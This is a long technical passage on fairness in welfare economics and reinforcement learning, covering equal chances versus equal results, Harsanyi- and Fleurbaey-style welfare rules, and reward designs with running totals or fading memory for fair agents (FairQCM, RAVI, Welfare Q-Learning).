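The philosopher John Broome tried to keep both independence and Diamond's intuition. If it is unfair to give A the unit without a toss, then B suffers an unfairness that B would not suffer after losing a fair toss. The two outcomes looked the same only because the description left this out. Once the description includes the unfairness, an evaluator can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility.

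Suppose having had a fair chance is worth 0.2 to the loser. Giving A the unit directly is then worth 1 in total, and tossing for it is worth 1.2 whoever wins. This is the earlier method of recording the toss and rewarding it. The designer has to set a value for the chance, so the agent will skip the toss if arranging it reduces the total by more than 0.2.

The record also has to include the odds. A toss that gives B a 1 per cent chance is hardly fair, and we can't infer the odds from knowing that a toss took place and who won. If the agent draws from its own stochastic policy, the designer must write those probabilities into the state and decide how much reward to assign to each.

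Critics usually object that Broome's approach makes the independence axiom empty, because no preference can violate it if we can always redescribe the outcomes. Broome answered that we may distinguish two outcomes only if the difference between them could justify a preference. Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about whether having had a chance is such a difference, so redescribing the outcomes moves their dispute from the axioms to the list of outcomes. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) accepts that the description of an outcome could include having had a chance to win, because that is a fact about one person. Fleurbaey prefers to account for how the others fared openly in the social criterion rather than in individual utility, because that is not a fact about one person.

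### The mother who keeps tossing

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) imagined a mother who could give a present to one of her two children. She would rather let a random draw decide than choose herself, and Machina thought this was rationally defensible.

Critics argue that such a preference is inconsistent over time. Suppose the draw favours the daughter. The mother can now give her the present or draw again, the same options she had before the draw. If she preferred to draw then, she should prefer to draw again now, so she never gives the present to anyone.

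The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that a decision can depend on the past. The mother calculates each child's expected utility as of the time before the first draw, when each had an even chance. Drawing again would not improve on that, so, as Fleurbaey summarises the reply, she does not need to.

This works for an agent too, if it remembers the toss and commits to the plan it made at the start. An agent that keeps recalculating everyone's chances from the present state will behave like the critics' version of the mother. The designer also has to decide when the calculation begins. If the son lost last year's draw, he may think this year's should take that into account, and the idea of equal chances doesn't determine whether it should.

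### Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule

In 1992 Epstein and Segal asked what could replace Harsanyi's sum. They kept the Pareto principle and expected utility for individuals, but replaced the evaluator's independence axiom with two weaker conditions. Both apply when the evaluator is indifferent between X and Y. Under the first, if some people prefer X and others prefer Y, any lottery between the two is better than either. Under the second, a lottery giving X with probability ¾ and Y with probability ¼ is just as good as one with the probabilities reversed.

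For two people, the evaluator must then maximise a quadratic function of their expected utilities:

Φ = αU_A + βU_B + γU_A² + δU_B² + εU_A U_B,

with constants that make Φ increase with both utilities and favour mixtures. One example is U_A + U_B + U_A U_B. Giving a unit to A scores 1, and so does giving it to B. A fair toss scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25, and a toss with odds of 3 to 1 scores about 1.19 whichever person it favours. Because expected utilities are linear in the visit counts when they come from Markov rewards, Φ is then a curved function of the occupancy measure.

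Nash welfare applied to expected returns belongs to this family when there are two people, since it is then the U_A U_B term alone, but not when there are three. For example, the lists (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8. Mixing three quarters of (1, 1, 8) with one quarter of (2, 2, 2) gives expected amounts with a product of 10.2, while reversing the proportions gives 10.7. Mandal and Gan's axioms therefore lead to a different rule from Epstein and Segal's for larger groups, although both sets concern equal chances.

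### The case for equal results

Fleurbaey's main argument against equal chances uses a climate example. A change in climate will either help people at high latitudes and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse, with equal odds. Suppose each region has 5 units of wellbeing without the change, while with it one region will have 9 and the other 1. Everyone's expected wellbeing is still 5, so an evaluator who looks at expectations considers the change harmless. But the same evaluator agrees that both possible outcomes, (9, 1) and (1, 9), are worse than (5, 5), so the change is certain to make things worse by the evaluator's own standard.

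Fleurbaey's dominance principle rules this out. Under this principle, one plan is at least as good overall as another if it leads to at least as good a distribution in every possible state of the world. Fleurbaey defends it by imagining an adviser who judges final distributions as you do and knows the true state. In the climate example, the adviser would reject the change whatever the true state is. Fleurbaey argues that since you already know what the advice would be, you should follow it.

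Preferring Diamond's toss also violates dominance. The toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an impartial evaluator considers each as good as the (1, 0) that would have resulted without it. The example is less persuasive here than in the climate case, because the toss leaves nobody worse off and a supporter can reply, as Broome does, that the outcomes differ. In the climate case, a supporter would have to say that an even chance of ruin partly compensates for ruin.

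Aiming for equal results also has a problem. Suppose one plan gives two people 9 and 81, an alternative gives them 25 and 64, and under either plan a coin flip decides who gets which amount. If the welfare of a distribution is the sum of square roots, then however the coin lands, the first plan scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the alternative scores 5 + 8 = 13. An evaluator who wants equal results therefore chooses the alternative, even though each person's expected amount is higher under the first plan (45 rather than 44.5).

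The usual defence is that people who agree on a gamble may agree only because they don't know who will lose, and that one of them would object once they knew. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which two people both prefer the worse of two plans because they have different information. There are three possible states, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The first plan pays both people 100 in the outer states and nothing in the middle one, and the second does the opposite. Person A learns that the third state has been ruled out, and person B learns that the first has. Each now gives the first plan a 96 per cent chance of paying, so both prefer it, although their combined information shows that it will pay nothing.

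This defence doesn't apply when everyone gets the same outcome. Suppose two people will either both get 9 or both get 1, with equal odds, and the alternative is 4.5 each for certain. The gamble gives each person a higher expected amount, 5, and they end up equal either way. Yet the sum of square roots averages 4 for the gamble and is 4.24 for the certain option, so the rule favours the certain option, a more cautious choice than either person asked for.

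Fleurbaey removes this flaw by scoring each final distribution and averaging the scores, weighted by probability. The score is the distribution's equally distributed equivalent, the amount that would be just as good if everyone had it. In the shared gamble the scores are 9 and 1, which average 5, so the gamble now ranks higher. In the climate example, (9, 1) is only as good as 4 each, less than the 5 each person already has. Fleurbaey proves that, given continuity, only rules of this form satisfy dominance, follow people's expectations when they all face the same risk, and respect unanimous preferences when there is no risk.

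The rule also determines which version of Nash welfare to use. If the amounts are people's own utilities, that version is the geometric mean, rather than the product or the sum of logarithms. The geometric mean makes a certain (2, 2) exactly as good as an even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3).

But it violates separability. Suppose A can have 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1, and the only other person, C, is already dead. If C's life was worth 0, the gamble scores higher, at 1.25 against 1.125. If C's life was worth 9, the certain option scores higher, at 6.56 against 6.5. Whether A should take the gamble therefore depends on how good C's life was. An agent following this rule would need to know how well off everyone it counts is or was, including people it can't affect.

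Adler and Sanchirico also favour equal results, and advise policymakers to seek "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Following this advice means spending more on preventing disasters such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, in which everyone faces a small risk but a few people end up severely harmed.

### Separability over people and chance events

A designer might hope to avoid the conflict by requiring less of the evaluator than expected utility. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, show that this doesn't work. They arrange the possible amounts in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each chance event:

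| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | x₁ | x₂ |
| B | y₁ | y₂ |

Their conditions are that larger amounts are better and that the ranking is continuous and separable by both rows and columns. Separability by rows means that how we rank A's prospects does not depend on B's. Separability by columns means that how we rank distributions on heads does not depend on what would have happened on tails. The ranking of distributions must also be the same in every column. These conditions do not involve probability or averages.

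The row for A and the column for heads overlap in one cell. By Gorman's result about overlapping groups, separability spreads from rows and columns to every set of cells, and Debreu's theorem then turns the whole ranking into a sum with one term per cell. Since the ranking of distributions is the same on heads as on tails, the terms for tails must be a fixed multiple of those for heads. The multiples behave as probabilities, and the ranking becomes

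W = p₁[g(x₁) + h(y₁)] + p₂[g(x₂) + h(y₂)].

This is Harsanyi's sum again, but here expected utility is derived rather than assumed. The functions g and h can still have diminishing returns, but the theorem excludes any term that links two people or two chance events. An evaluator who wants equal chances has to drop separability by columns, because whether A should get the unit on heads depends on whether B would get it on tails. An evaluator who wants equal results has to drop separability by rows, because if B gets a unit on only one side of the coin, A's unit should come on the same side, even though A doesn't care which side it is.

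Mongin and Pivato call the finding ambivalent because it strengthens Harsanyi's case for the sum but also shows how narrow the assumptions behind it are. They leave one way to avoid the result, which is to let the ranking of distributions depend on how the chance event turns out. A designer would then have to say that (1, 0) is better on heads than on tails, and which side a fair coin lands on is hardly a reason for that.

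### Caring about both

Some rules give weight to both kinds of evenness. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in 1997. The evaluator draws up several sets of weights for the cells of the grid, calculates the weighted average of the amounts under each set, and keeps the lowest result. With four sets of weights that Mongin and Pivato use as an illustration, the scores are:

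| Plan | Equal chances | Equal results | Lowest weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gets 1 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A coin decides who gets 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each gets 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both get 1 on heads, nothing on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last column ranks the toss above favouritism and below an even split, which is probably how most people would rank them. But the designer has to choose the weights, which have no obvious interpretation. Fleurbaey objects that mixtures of the two approaches inherit the drawbacks of both. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019) offers two more compromises, in a framework that treats objective and subjective uncertainty separately.

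### The same dispute in reinforcement learning

Researchers on fair reinforcement learning have divided along these lines, mostly without referring to the older debate. Fan and colleagues optimise expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues, in their 2026 work on steering trained agents, state equal chances as their goal and reject expected welfare because the welfare function is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but to favour one of them, Siddique and colleagues would need an argument like Diamond's, or the objection that maximising expected welfare can mean choosing a policy that gives everyone a worse expected outcome.

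Chouaki and colleagues defend expected welfare by arguing that people often live through only a single run. Their example is a group of power plants that should serve every neighbourhood properly each day, not just on average over many days. They compare a policy that leads to (5, 2) or (3, 4) with one that leads to (8, 0) or (1, 7), each with equal odds, and measure welfare as the product of the two returns. The expected returns are (4, 3) and (4.5, 3.5), so the welfare of expected returns is 12 for the first policy and 15.75 for the second. The expected welfare is 11 for the first policy and 3.5 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

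The second policy gives both recipients a higher expected return, so preferring the first violates the Pareto principle as Mandal and Gan apply it. Chouaki and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the principle should take a different form here. They suggest first-order stochastic dominance, under which a policy is better for someone only if it makes them at least as likely to reach any given level of return. The second policy fails that test because it leaves one recipient with nothing half the time, which never happens under the first.

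Many runs with the same people bring the two objectives closer, as with the repeated coin tosses, but this helps only if, for those people, good runs make up for bad ones. A good average doesn't make up for a neighbourhood losing power one day in two, but it may well satisfy a customer whose deliveries are sometimes early and sometimes late. If it does, the policy with the higher averages is the sensible choice.

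### What people choose

Experiments suggest that many people care about equality in both chances and results. *Dictating the Risk* (Brock, Lange and Ozbay, 2013) used versions of the dictator game, in which one participant decides how much to share with another. In some versions, giving raised the recipient's chance of winning a prize instead of providing a guaranteed amount. People who gave more in the ordinary game were more likely to equalise chances, but participants generally gave less when the recipient faced risk. The researchers concluded that a combination of concern for chances and concern for results might best describe this pattern, since neither could explain it alone.

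Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *Give me a chance!*, also let participants share chances of winning. In one condition only one of the two people could win, so the final result was equally lopsided whatever the participant did. Some participants still gave chances away. Under expected utility, someone who cares only about who wins should keep every chance if they prefer to win, and give every chance away if they prefer the other person to win. Sharing the chances makes sense only if they are exactly indifferent, so this behaviour is close to failing the coin-toss test.

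*Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) studied what people think is fair after a gamble. Participants first chose between safe and risky options, and others then decided whether to redistribute the earnings. Many considered only whether people had the same opportunities beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequality due to luck and inequality due to different choices. Impartial spectators and people with money at stake showed the same patterns. None of the welfare functions considered so far can distinguish luck from choice, because they take only the amounts as input.

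People also disagree with the axioms when no chance is involved. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of income inequality*, asked more than a thousand students to compare (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). Moving one unit from the person with 7 to the person with 4 turns the first list into the second, so by the transfer principle the second is less unequal. Only about a third of the students agreed.

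*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees. Some members of the group had richer fields than others, and the assistant could either maximise the total harvest or give priority to the worst-off. Participants who didn't know which field they would have chose priority for the worst-off more often than those who knew. They also cited fairness more often and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, which counts against the reading, suggested by Harsanyi's approach, that participants were merely being cautious about their own position. Participants did not choose whether the assistant should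 use a lottery, so the studies provide little evidence about the coin toss.

There is no settled figure for the share of people who fail the coin-toss test. The average chance that participants give away doesn't show how many fail, because a few generous participants and many slightly generous ones can produce the same average. Counting everyone who chooses a toss over picking someone doesn't work either, since an indifferent person may toss a coin to avoid responsibility. A clean count would include only people who accept a slightly smaller prize in return for the toss.

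Small prizes in a laboratory are also a poor guide to choices about hospital beds or water. Someone who misses out on ten dollars loses little, so sharing the chance is an easy courtesy. With a hospital bed at stake, some people might insist on a lottery and others might refuse to leave the decision to luck. Hypothetical questions can describe stakes that high, but respondents don't have to face the person who lost.

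## Writing the reward when one exists: evenness within a state, and memory for evenness over a run

Experiments can't settle whether a designer should aim for equal chances or equal results, but what the designer has to build depends on that choice. A scalar reward can represent either equal results or evenness judged moment by moment, because both pass the coin-toss test. Most of the designer's work is deciding what the state has to contain.

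### When the state shows who has what

Suppose each state s already lists what everyone has, as x(s). The designer can then pick any welfare function W and set the reward to

r(s) = W(x(s)).

A reward function only has to assign one number to each state, and the definition of an MDP doesn't restrict how the designer calculates it. The designer can even use the generalised Gini rule, which isn't separable between people, because the return adds rewards across steps, not across people.

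The water truck fits this case once its state includes the level in each village's tank. Say both tanks start with 1 unit, each village uses 1 unit a day, and a visit adds 2. If the truck alternates, starting in East, the levels in East and West at the end of each day are (2, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1) and so on. If it stays in East, West's tank is empty from the end of the first day. If the reward is the lower of the two levels, alternating earns 1 every second day and staying earns nothing. The agent needs no separate record of past visits, because the tank levels already reflect them.

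Over a run, such a reward adds up the welfare of each moment. This is the day-by-day reading applied to what people have rather than to what they receive that day, so it can favour taking turns here, although it gave every policy a score of 0 in the two-day example.

### A reward for human power

The penalty on unequal power that Heitzig and Potham propose is a reward of this kind. In full, it has three exponents:

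X_h = Σ_g p_h(g)^ζ

U = −( Σ_h X_h^(−ξ) )^η.

Here p_h(g) is the probability that person h reaches goal g when pursuing it. X_h is roughly the number of options h has, and its base-2 logarithm is h's power in bits. U is the robot's reward for being in the state.

The exponent ζ applies to one person's options and favours reliable ones. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, which between them have four different goals as possible results, has X = 4 × (½)^ζ. With ζ = 2 this is 1, the same as for a single certain outcome.

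Between people, ξ sets how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Suppose two people have four options each. With ξ = 1, a person with X options adds 1/X to the penalty, which starts at ¼ + ¼ = ½. If one of them drops to two options, their term alone is ½, so no number of extra options for the other can bring the penalty back down to ½. With ξ = ½, each term is 1/√X and the penalty starts at 1, so raising the other person to 12 options is enough to make up for the same loss.

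If two people start with equal power, no gain to the second can offset a loss of 1/ξ bits to the first. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 so that the robot never takes away someone's last binary choice to give more to a person who already has one. Gains to others can still offset smaller losses. When people have many options, taking one option from someone can be worth it if an equally powerful person gains two, or if someone with twice as many options gains five.

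*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adopts this property as an axiom called "limited trade-off", alongside the transfer principle. It also has axioms about time, including an impatience axiom, under which moving power to an earlier moment is an improvement.

The last exponent, η, is the one that leads Heitzig and Potham's robot to prefer two people swapping between 1 and 2 bits to both rising from 1 bit to 2. Within a single moment it changes nothing, since raising every penalty to the same positive power keeps their order. With ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and no discounting, the returns are

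swapping: −(0.75^1.1 + 0.75^1.1) ≈ −1.457

rising together: −(1^1.1 + 0.5^1.1) ≈ −1.467.

Swapping has a slightly higher return, as Heitzig and Potham intend, but discounting can reverse the result if the better moment comes first. When both people have 2 bits and then 1, the return is −(0.467 + γ), which is higher than the return from swapping for any γ below about 0.967. Heitzig and Potham's simulation uses a γ of 0.99, which is above that threshold.

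The same exponent also determines how the robot treats risk, because expected return averages over chance in the same way as it adds over time. The robot prefers a certain moment with one person at 1 bit and the other at 2 to a gamble with equal chances of both having 1 or both having 2, by the same margin per moment. A designer therefore can't use η to discourage uneven moments without also making the robot more cautious about gambles.

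What people can achieve depends on what the robot will do later, so X, unlike an ordinary reward, depends on the robot's own policy. Heitzig and Potham therefore have to solve for X and the policy together. If no state can recur, working backwards from the end gives a unique solution. Otherwise there may be several.

They also work out how the robot would split a resource between two people. If power in bits grows in proportion to the resource, or with diminishing returns, the robot splits it equally. But if a share m of one unit gives m² bits, the robot gives everything to one person. That has a total penalty of 1.5 before applying η, while an equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit and has a total penalty of 1.68. The reward still obeys the transfer principle, which applies to bits of power and not to the resource. Raising ξ to 4 restores the equal split.

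These results come from analysis. The simulation contained only one human, so it couldn't test how the robot would share power between people. The human was stuck behind a locked door in a small grid world. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without a reward for any of these steps.

### One person always ahead

Suppose that at every moment one person has 2 bits of power and the other has 1. In one history the same person always has the 2 bits, and in another they take turns. The penalty is 0.75 at every moment in both histories, so they have the same return for any values of ξ, η and the discount factor.

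Both histories are uneven at each moment, but only one is uneven overall. The reward treats (2, 1) and (1, 2) alike, as anonymity requires, so the robot's total penalty doesn't depend on who was ahead. Giving the two states different rewards doesn't help, because a policy that splits its time evenly between them would then earn the average of what the two one-sided policies earn, as with the truck's visits to East and West.

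The designer has to put the missing information into the state. If the state includes each person's sum of bits so far, two moments in which the people take turns being ahead end at (3, 3), and two moments with the same person ahead end at (4, 2). The sum of 2^(−total) over the two people is 0.25 at (3, 3) and 0.3125 at (4, 2), so a penalty applied at the end can distinguish them.

### Adding running totals

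The two-day assistant is small enough to build in full. Its state was only the day. Now it also includes a and b, the units of help that A and B have received so far. The first day's reward is 0 whoever gets help, and the second day's reward is the smaller of the final totals:

| State on the second day | Help A | Help B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A has 1, B has 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A has 0, B has 1 | 1 | 0 |

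We solve this backwards, starting with the second day. The best action in either state is then to help the person who missed out, which earns 1. Both states are therefore worth 1, so on the first day the agent can help either person. Alternating in either order has a return of 1, and helping the same person twice has a return of 0. Without a and b in the state, the two rows of the table would have to be identical.

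The new state also separates the three policies that previously had the same occupancy measure. Each row below gives the probabilities of the four second-day entries, labelled by who gets help on each day:

| Policy | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One toss, winner gets both days | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| One toss for who goes first, then alternate | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
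| Fresh coin each day | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is still a linear function of the visit counts, so standard algorithms apply. The same is true of every welfare function of the totals. Siddique and colleagues prove the general result for what they call a welfare-augmented MDP, whose state is the original state plus everyone's cumulative reward.

In a long run, a single reward at the end gives the agent little to learn from. The designer can instead reward the change in welfare at each step, as Siddique and colleagues do in a setting without discounting. With a discount factor γ below 1, an agent could increase its total discounted reward by raising welfare early and letting it fall again, because the early gain counts for more than the later loss. Setting each reward to γ times the new welfare, minus the old welfare, prevents this. The intermediate terms then cancel in the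 discounted sum, leaving the discounted final welfare minus the starting welfare.

A single scalar reward can combine harms over several periods. In the problem of the three employees and the toxic substances, Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer should attend to daily, monthly and long-run exposure together, and that existing methods handle only one of these at a time. If the state includes the month's doses, the designer can subtract the daily harm from the reward every day and the monthly harm on day 30. Memory doesn't help with their long-run term, because that term applies the harm formula to expected doses.

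### What happens without the totals

A designer might calculate the reward from the totals but forget to show them to the agent. This does no harm in the two-day example, because nothing random happens and the agent knows which day it is, so it can learn to help A on the first day and B on the second.

Now suppose chance decides who gets help on the first day, perhaps because only one of them is at home. An agent that can see the totals helps the other person on the second day and always scores 1. An agent that can't see the totals sees the same state in both cases, so whatever it does, it is right half the time and scores 0.5 on average.

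The loss from not tracking what each person has received grows with the number of people. In an environment described by Fan and colleagues, one of n people, chosen at random, first receives 1 unit. The agent then chooses one person to leave out and gives 1 unit to everyone else. If it leaves out the person who already has a unit, everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare (here the geometric mean) is 1. Otherwise, the person left out has nothing and Nash welfare is 0. An agent that tracks the totals always scores 1, while one that doesn't has a 1 in n chance of choosing correctly, so its expected score with twenty people is 0.05.

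If the agent can't observe the totals, its reward appears to vary at random during training. The same action in the same observed state earns 1 in some runs and 0 in others, and more training doesn't make it predictable. Since every action has the same average reward, the agent may settle on one person and serve only them from then on. When a designer sees this pattern, the first thing to check is whether the agent's inputs include the totals.

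An agent that does not track totals can sometimes still distribute its effects evenly. Fan and colleagues simulated a taxi that had to balance trips for passengers at several pick-up points. A policy that depends only on the current state can balance them by driving one large loop, whereas a policy that tracks totals can serve one point several times before moving to the next. The policy that tracked totals had higher Nash welfare and a higher total.

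### Judging a run more than once

A reward paid only at the end can't distinguish Alamdari and colleagues' two vaccine plans, which end with the same totals. The designer can keep the same memory and change when the agent is paid. If the reward is the smaller running total, in thousands, the plans earn:

| When the agent is paid | A first, then B | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After month 4 only | 40 | 40 |
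| After months 2 and 4 | 40 | 60 |
| Every month | 60 | 100 |

The rows are long-term fairness, periodic fairness with a period of two months, and anytime fairness if each step lasts a month. Alamdari and colleagues describe all three with a "fairness scheme", which consists of the status function, a filter function that picks the points at which to judge, and an aggregation function that combines the judgements into a score. Judging every second month requires one more item of memory, a counter that tracks whether the current month is even-numbered.

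A scheme turns directly into a reward if its aggregation function scores each chosen moment separately and adds up the scores. If only the worst moment in the run matters, the state would also have to include the lowest score so far, because a minimum isn't a sum.

Alamdari and colleagues also prove which status functions a finite memory can support. The function must take finitely many values, and for each value a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) must recognise the histories that lead to it. For example, one bit is enough to store whether A or B got help last. But a finite memory can't track how far A is ahead of B over a run that never ends, since the lead can grow without limit. In practice runs end, so a designer can usually store the totals.

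Even with the right state and reward, an agent may still learn slowly, because the extra memory multiplies the number of situations it has to experience. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, reduces this problem by relying on the fact that the memory doesn't affect how the environment behaves. If a customer takes a doughnut when the totals are (3, 1), the same customer would also have taken it at (3, 2). The algorithm has the rules for updating the totals and calculating the reward, so it can generate the experience the agent would have had with other totals and train on that as well.

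One test of FairQCM used a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut goes to waste if the agent offers it to someone who isn't there. The reward at each step was the sum of log(count + 1) over customers, or 0 if the doughnut went to waste. FairQCM achieved higher accumulated welfare than agents with other kinds of memory. One of those agents stored the same totals and received the same reward, so the gap between it and FairQCM reflects how hard the problem is to learn, not what the reward can express.

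An agent with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, did better than some of the agents with hand-built memories. It also learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

The results were similar for the simulated bank, which had four applicants in two groups and ran for 40 steps. FairQCM came closest to giving both groups the same number of loans, and every method reached the required profit margin of 10 per cent. Both environments are tiny, and Alamdari and colleagues leave tests in practical settings to future work.

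### Why memory is expensive

If the agent had to remember the complete order of events, the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the run. A hundred doughnuts can go to five people in 5¹⁰⁰ orders, or roughly 8 × 10⁶⁹. Remembering only each person's total takes far fewer states, because five totals can add up to 100 in about 4.6 million ways. With twenty people, though, the number of ways rises to about 5 × 10²¹.

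Fan and colleagues show that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. They prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case in polynomial time. Their proof builds on the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently so as to maximise Nash welfare. The items arrive one per step, and the agent chooses who gets each one. Finding the best policy then means finding the best division, which was already known to be hard even to approximate. Nothing in this setup is random, so the problem remains hard even when the designer can predict the environment perfectly.

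Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a list for each state and action of the reward each person can expect from then on. This avoids storing a value for every possible list of totals. To choose an action, the algorithm adds the stored list to the totals so far and picks the action whose result has the highest welfare. Fan and colleagues prove that the stored values converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. The stored values are calculated as if later choices will ignore the totals, but the agent will use them.

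### Rounding the totals

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an approximation with a guarantee. They first show that the best action depends on the history only through the totals, so the agent needs just the current state s, the list of totals R and the number of steps left, t. Without discounting, the optimal value satisfies

V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

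V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + r(s,a), t − 1),

where r(s,a) is the list of what each person receives and the sum is over possible next states s′. This is the backward calculation for the two-day assistant, written for any environment. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration or RAVI, rounds each total down to a multiple of α so that the table has a manageable size.

If the welfare function is smooth, meaning that small changes in the totals cause only small changes in welfare, then a fine enough grid keeps the loss below any limit the designer sets. The running time is proportional to

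|S|² |A| (T/α)ᵈ

for |S| states, |A| actions, T steps and d people. A naive search through histories takes time that grows at least as fast as |S|ᵀ. There is no conflict with the hardness result, because RAVI's running time is still exponential in the number of people.

The guarantee can also require tracking a very large number of totals. Suppose welfare is the sum of ln(total + 1) for two people over 100 steps, and the designer will accept a loss of at most 0.1. Peng and colleagues' formula then requires α = 0.00025, which gives 400,000 levels for each person and 160 billion pairs of totals, before counting states and actions.

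In their experiments, Peng and colleagues set α to 1. They used a taxi on a 15-by-15 grid that had 100 steps to serve two to five queues of passengers, and measured Nash welfare:

| Method | Two queues | Five queues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAVI | 7.56 | 2.31 |
| Welfare Q-Learning | 5.34 | 1.18 |
| Plan for one queue at a time, switching at fixed intervals | 6.41 | 0 |
| Fixed weighted sum | 0 | 0 |

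The weighted sum scored 0 because it always left some queue with nothing. RAVI's relative advantage over the other methods was largest when there were many queues. But with two queues and the smaller total as the welfare function, RAVI scored 3.0 and fixed-interval switching about 4.1. RAVI with a coarse grid can therefore do worse than fixed-interval switching, and the designer should compare the two before relying on RAVI.

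### Forgetting old inequalities

Rounding makes a table of totals smaller, but the table still grows with the length of the run. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, let old benefits fade instead. If uₜ is what a person receives at step t, the memory for that person is

Zₜ = γₚ Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

with a discount γₚ between 0 and 1 that applies to the past. At γₚ = 1 this is the ordinary total, and at γₚ = 0 only the present step counts. For any γₚ below 1, the memory can never exceed u_max/(1 − γₚ), where u_max is the most anyone can receive in one step. The proof is the same geometric series that keeps an endless return finite.

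Suppose nobody receives more than 1 unit per step. After 10,000 steps, an ordinary total can range from 0 to 10,000, but with γₚ = 0.99 the memory cannot exceed 100, however long the run. A benefit loses half its weight after about 69 steps. With γₚ = 0.9, the limit is 10 and the half-life is under 7 steps.

How quickly memory fades also determines how much a newcomer can claim for the time before they arrived. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. Suppose she receives 1 unit at each step. If the agent compares ordinary totals, Bob gets the next ten units. With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's remembered total is 6.5 when Bob arrives and fades as he catches up, so his total passes hers after five units.

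Kumar and Yeoh's experiment had ten people and two indivisible resources per step. Two of the people always valued the resources highly, so an agent that maximised the total would favour them every time. The reward gave a weight of 0.1 to the value of each allocation and 0.9 to the change in welfare. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated the training ten times.

The agent with ordinary totals shared well in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. The agents with fading memories kept inequality low in the longer runs too. With Nash welfare, γₚ = 0.9 was enough, but the agent needed γₚ = 0.99 when the welfare function was the smallest total. Kumar and Yeoh attribute this to the reward, which changes less often when only the worst-off person counts.

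Kumar and Yeoh's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that past-discounting is a practical necessity. Totals in the thousands are awkward inputs for a neural network, and that alone may explain much of the failure. One of Alamdari and colleagues' agents stored only each person's lead over the lowest total. Those numbers stay small as long as the agent shares fairly, and still show who is behind. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test that alternative at 10,000 steps.

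Fading also changes the goal. Without discounting of future reward, the rewards for changes in welfare add up to the welfare of the final memories, and with γₚ = 0.99 those memories mostly reflect the last few hundred steps. Kumar and Yeoh defend this by citing research in which people judged distant events less severely and forgave old wrongs more readily. But they accept that in long-term healthcare or education funding, correcting historical disparities may be the whole purpose.

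A fading memory can also understate a small, steady advantage that accumulates over a run. Summing the formula for Zₜ over the run shows that the gap between two people's true totals is about (1 − γₚ) times the sum of the gaps between their memories. If A's memory is 20.5 and B's is 20 throughout 10,000 steps with γₚ = 0.99, then A ends up about 50 units ahead, with roughly 2,050 to B's 2,000. The ratio is the same in the memories as in the totals, so this doesn't matter to a designer with a scale-invariant measure, but one who cares about absolute differences would see a gap of 0.5 when the true gap is about 50.

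## Optimising a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure when no reward exists

Adding memory doesn't help a designer who wants equal chances, because that goal fails the coin-toss test. The designer can instead apply the welfare function directly to the visit counts and search for the policy with the highest score.

### The set of possible visit counts

A list of numbers d(s,a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when no entry is negative and the visits balance. For every state s,

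Σₐ d(s,a) = start(s) + γ Σ₍ₛ′,ₐ′₎ P(s | s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The left side counts the visits to s. The right side counts the runs that begin there plus the arrivals from elsewhere, which come one step later and so carry a factor of γ. All these conditions are linear, so the solutions form a polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. To turn a point of the polytope back into a policy, we divide each d(s,a) by the total for that state, which gives the probability of choosing a in s.

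For the water truck, the discounted days in East and West always add up to 10, and East can have anywhere from 1 to 10. Suppose the designer wants 5 days in each. In one solution, the truck leaves East at the end of every day there, which accounts for all 5 discounted days, and leaves West at the end of 4.44 of its 5 discounted days. East's count balances, since 1 + 0.9 × 4.44 ≈ 5. Dividing the discounted departures from each place by the discounted days there gives a policy of leaving East every night and leaving West with probability 8/9.

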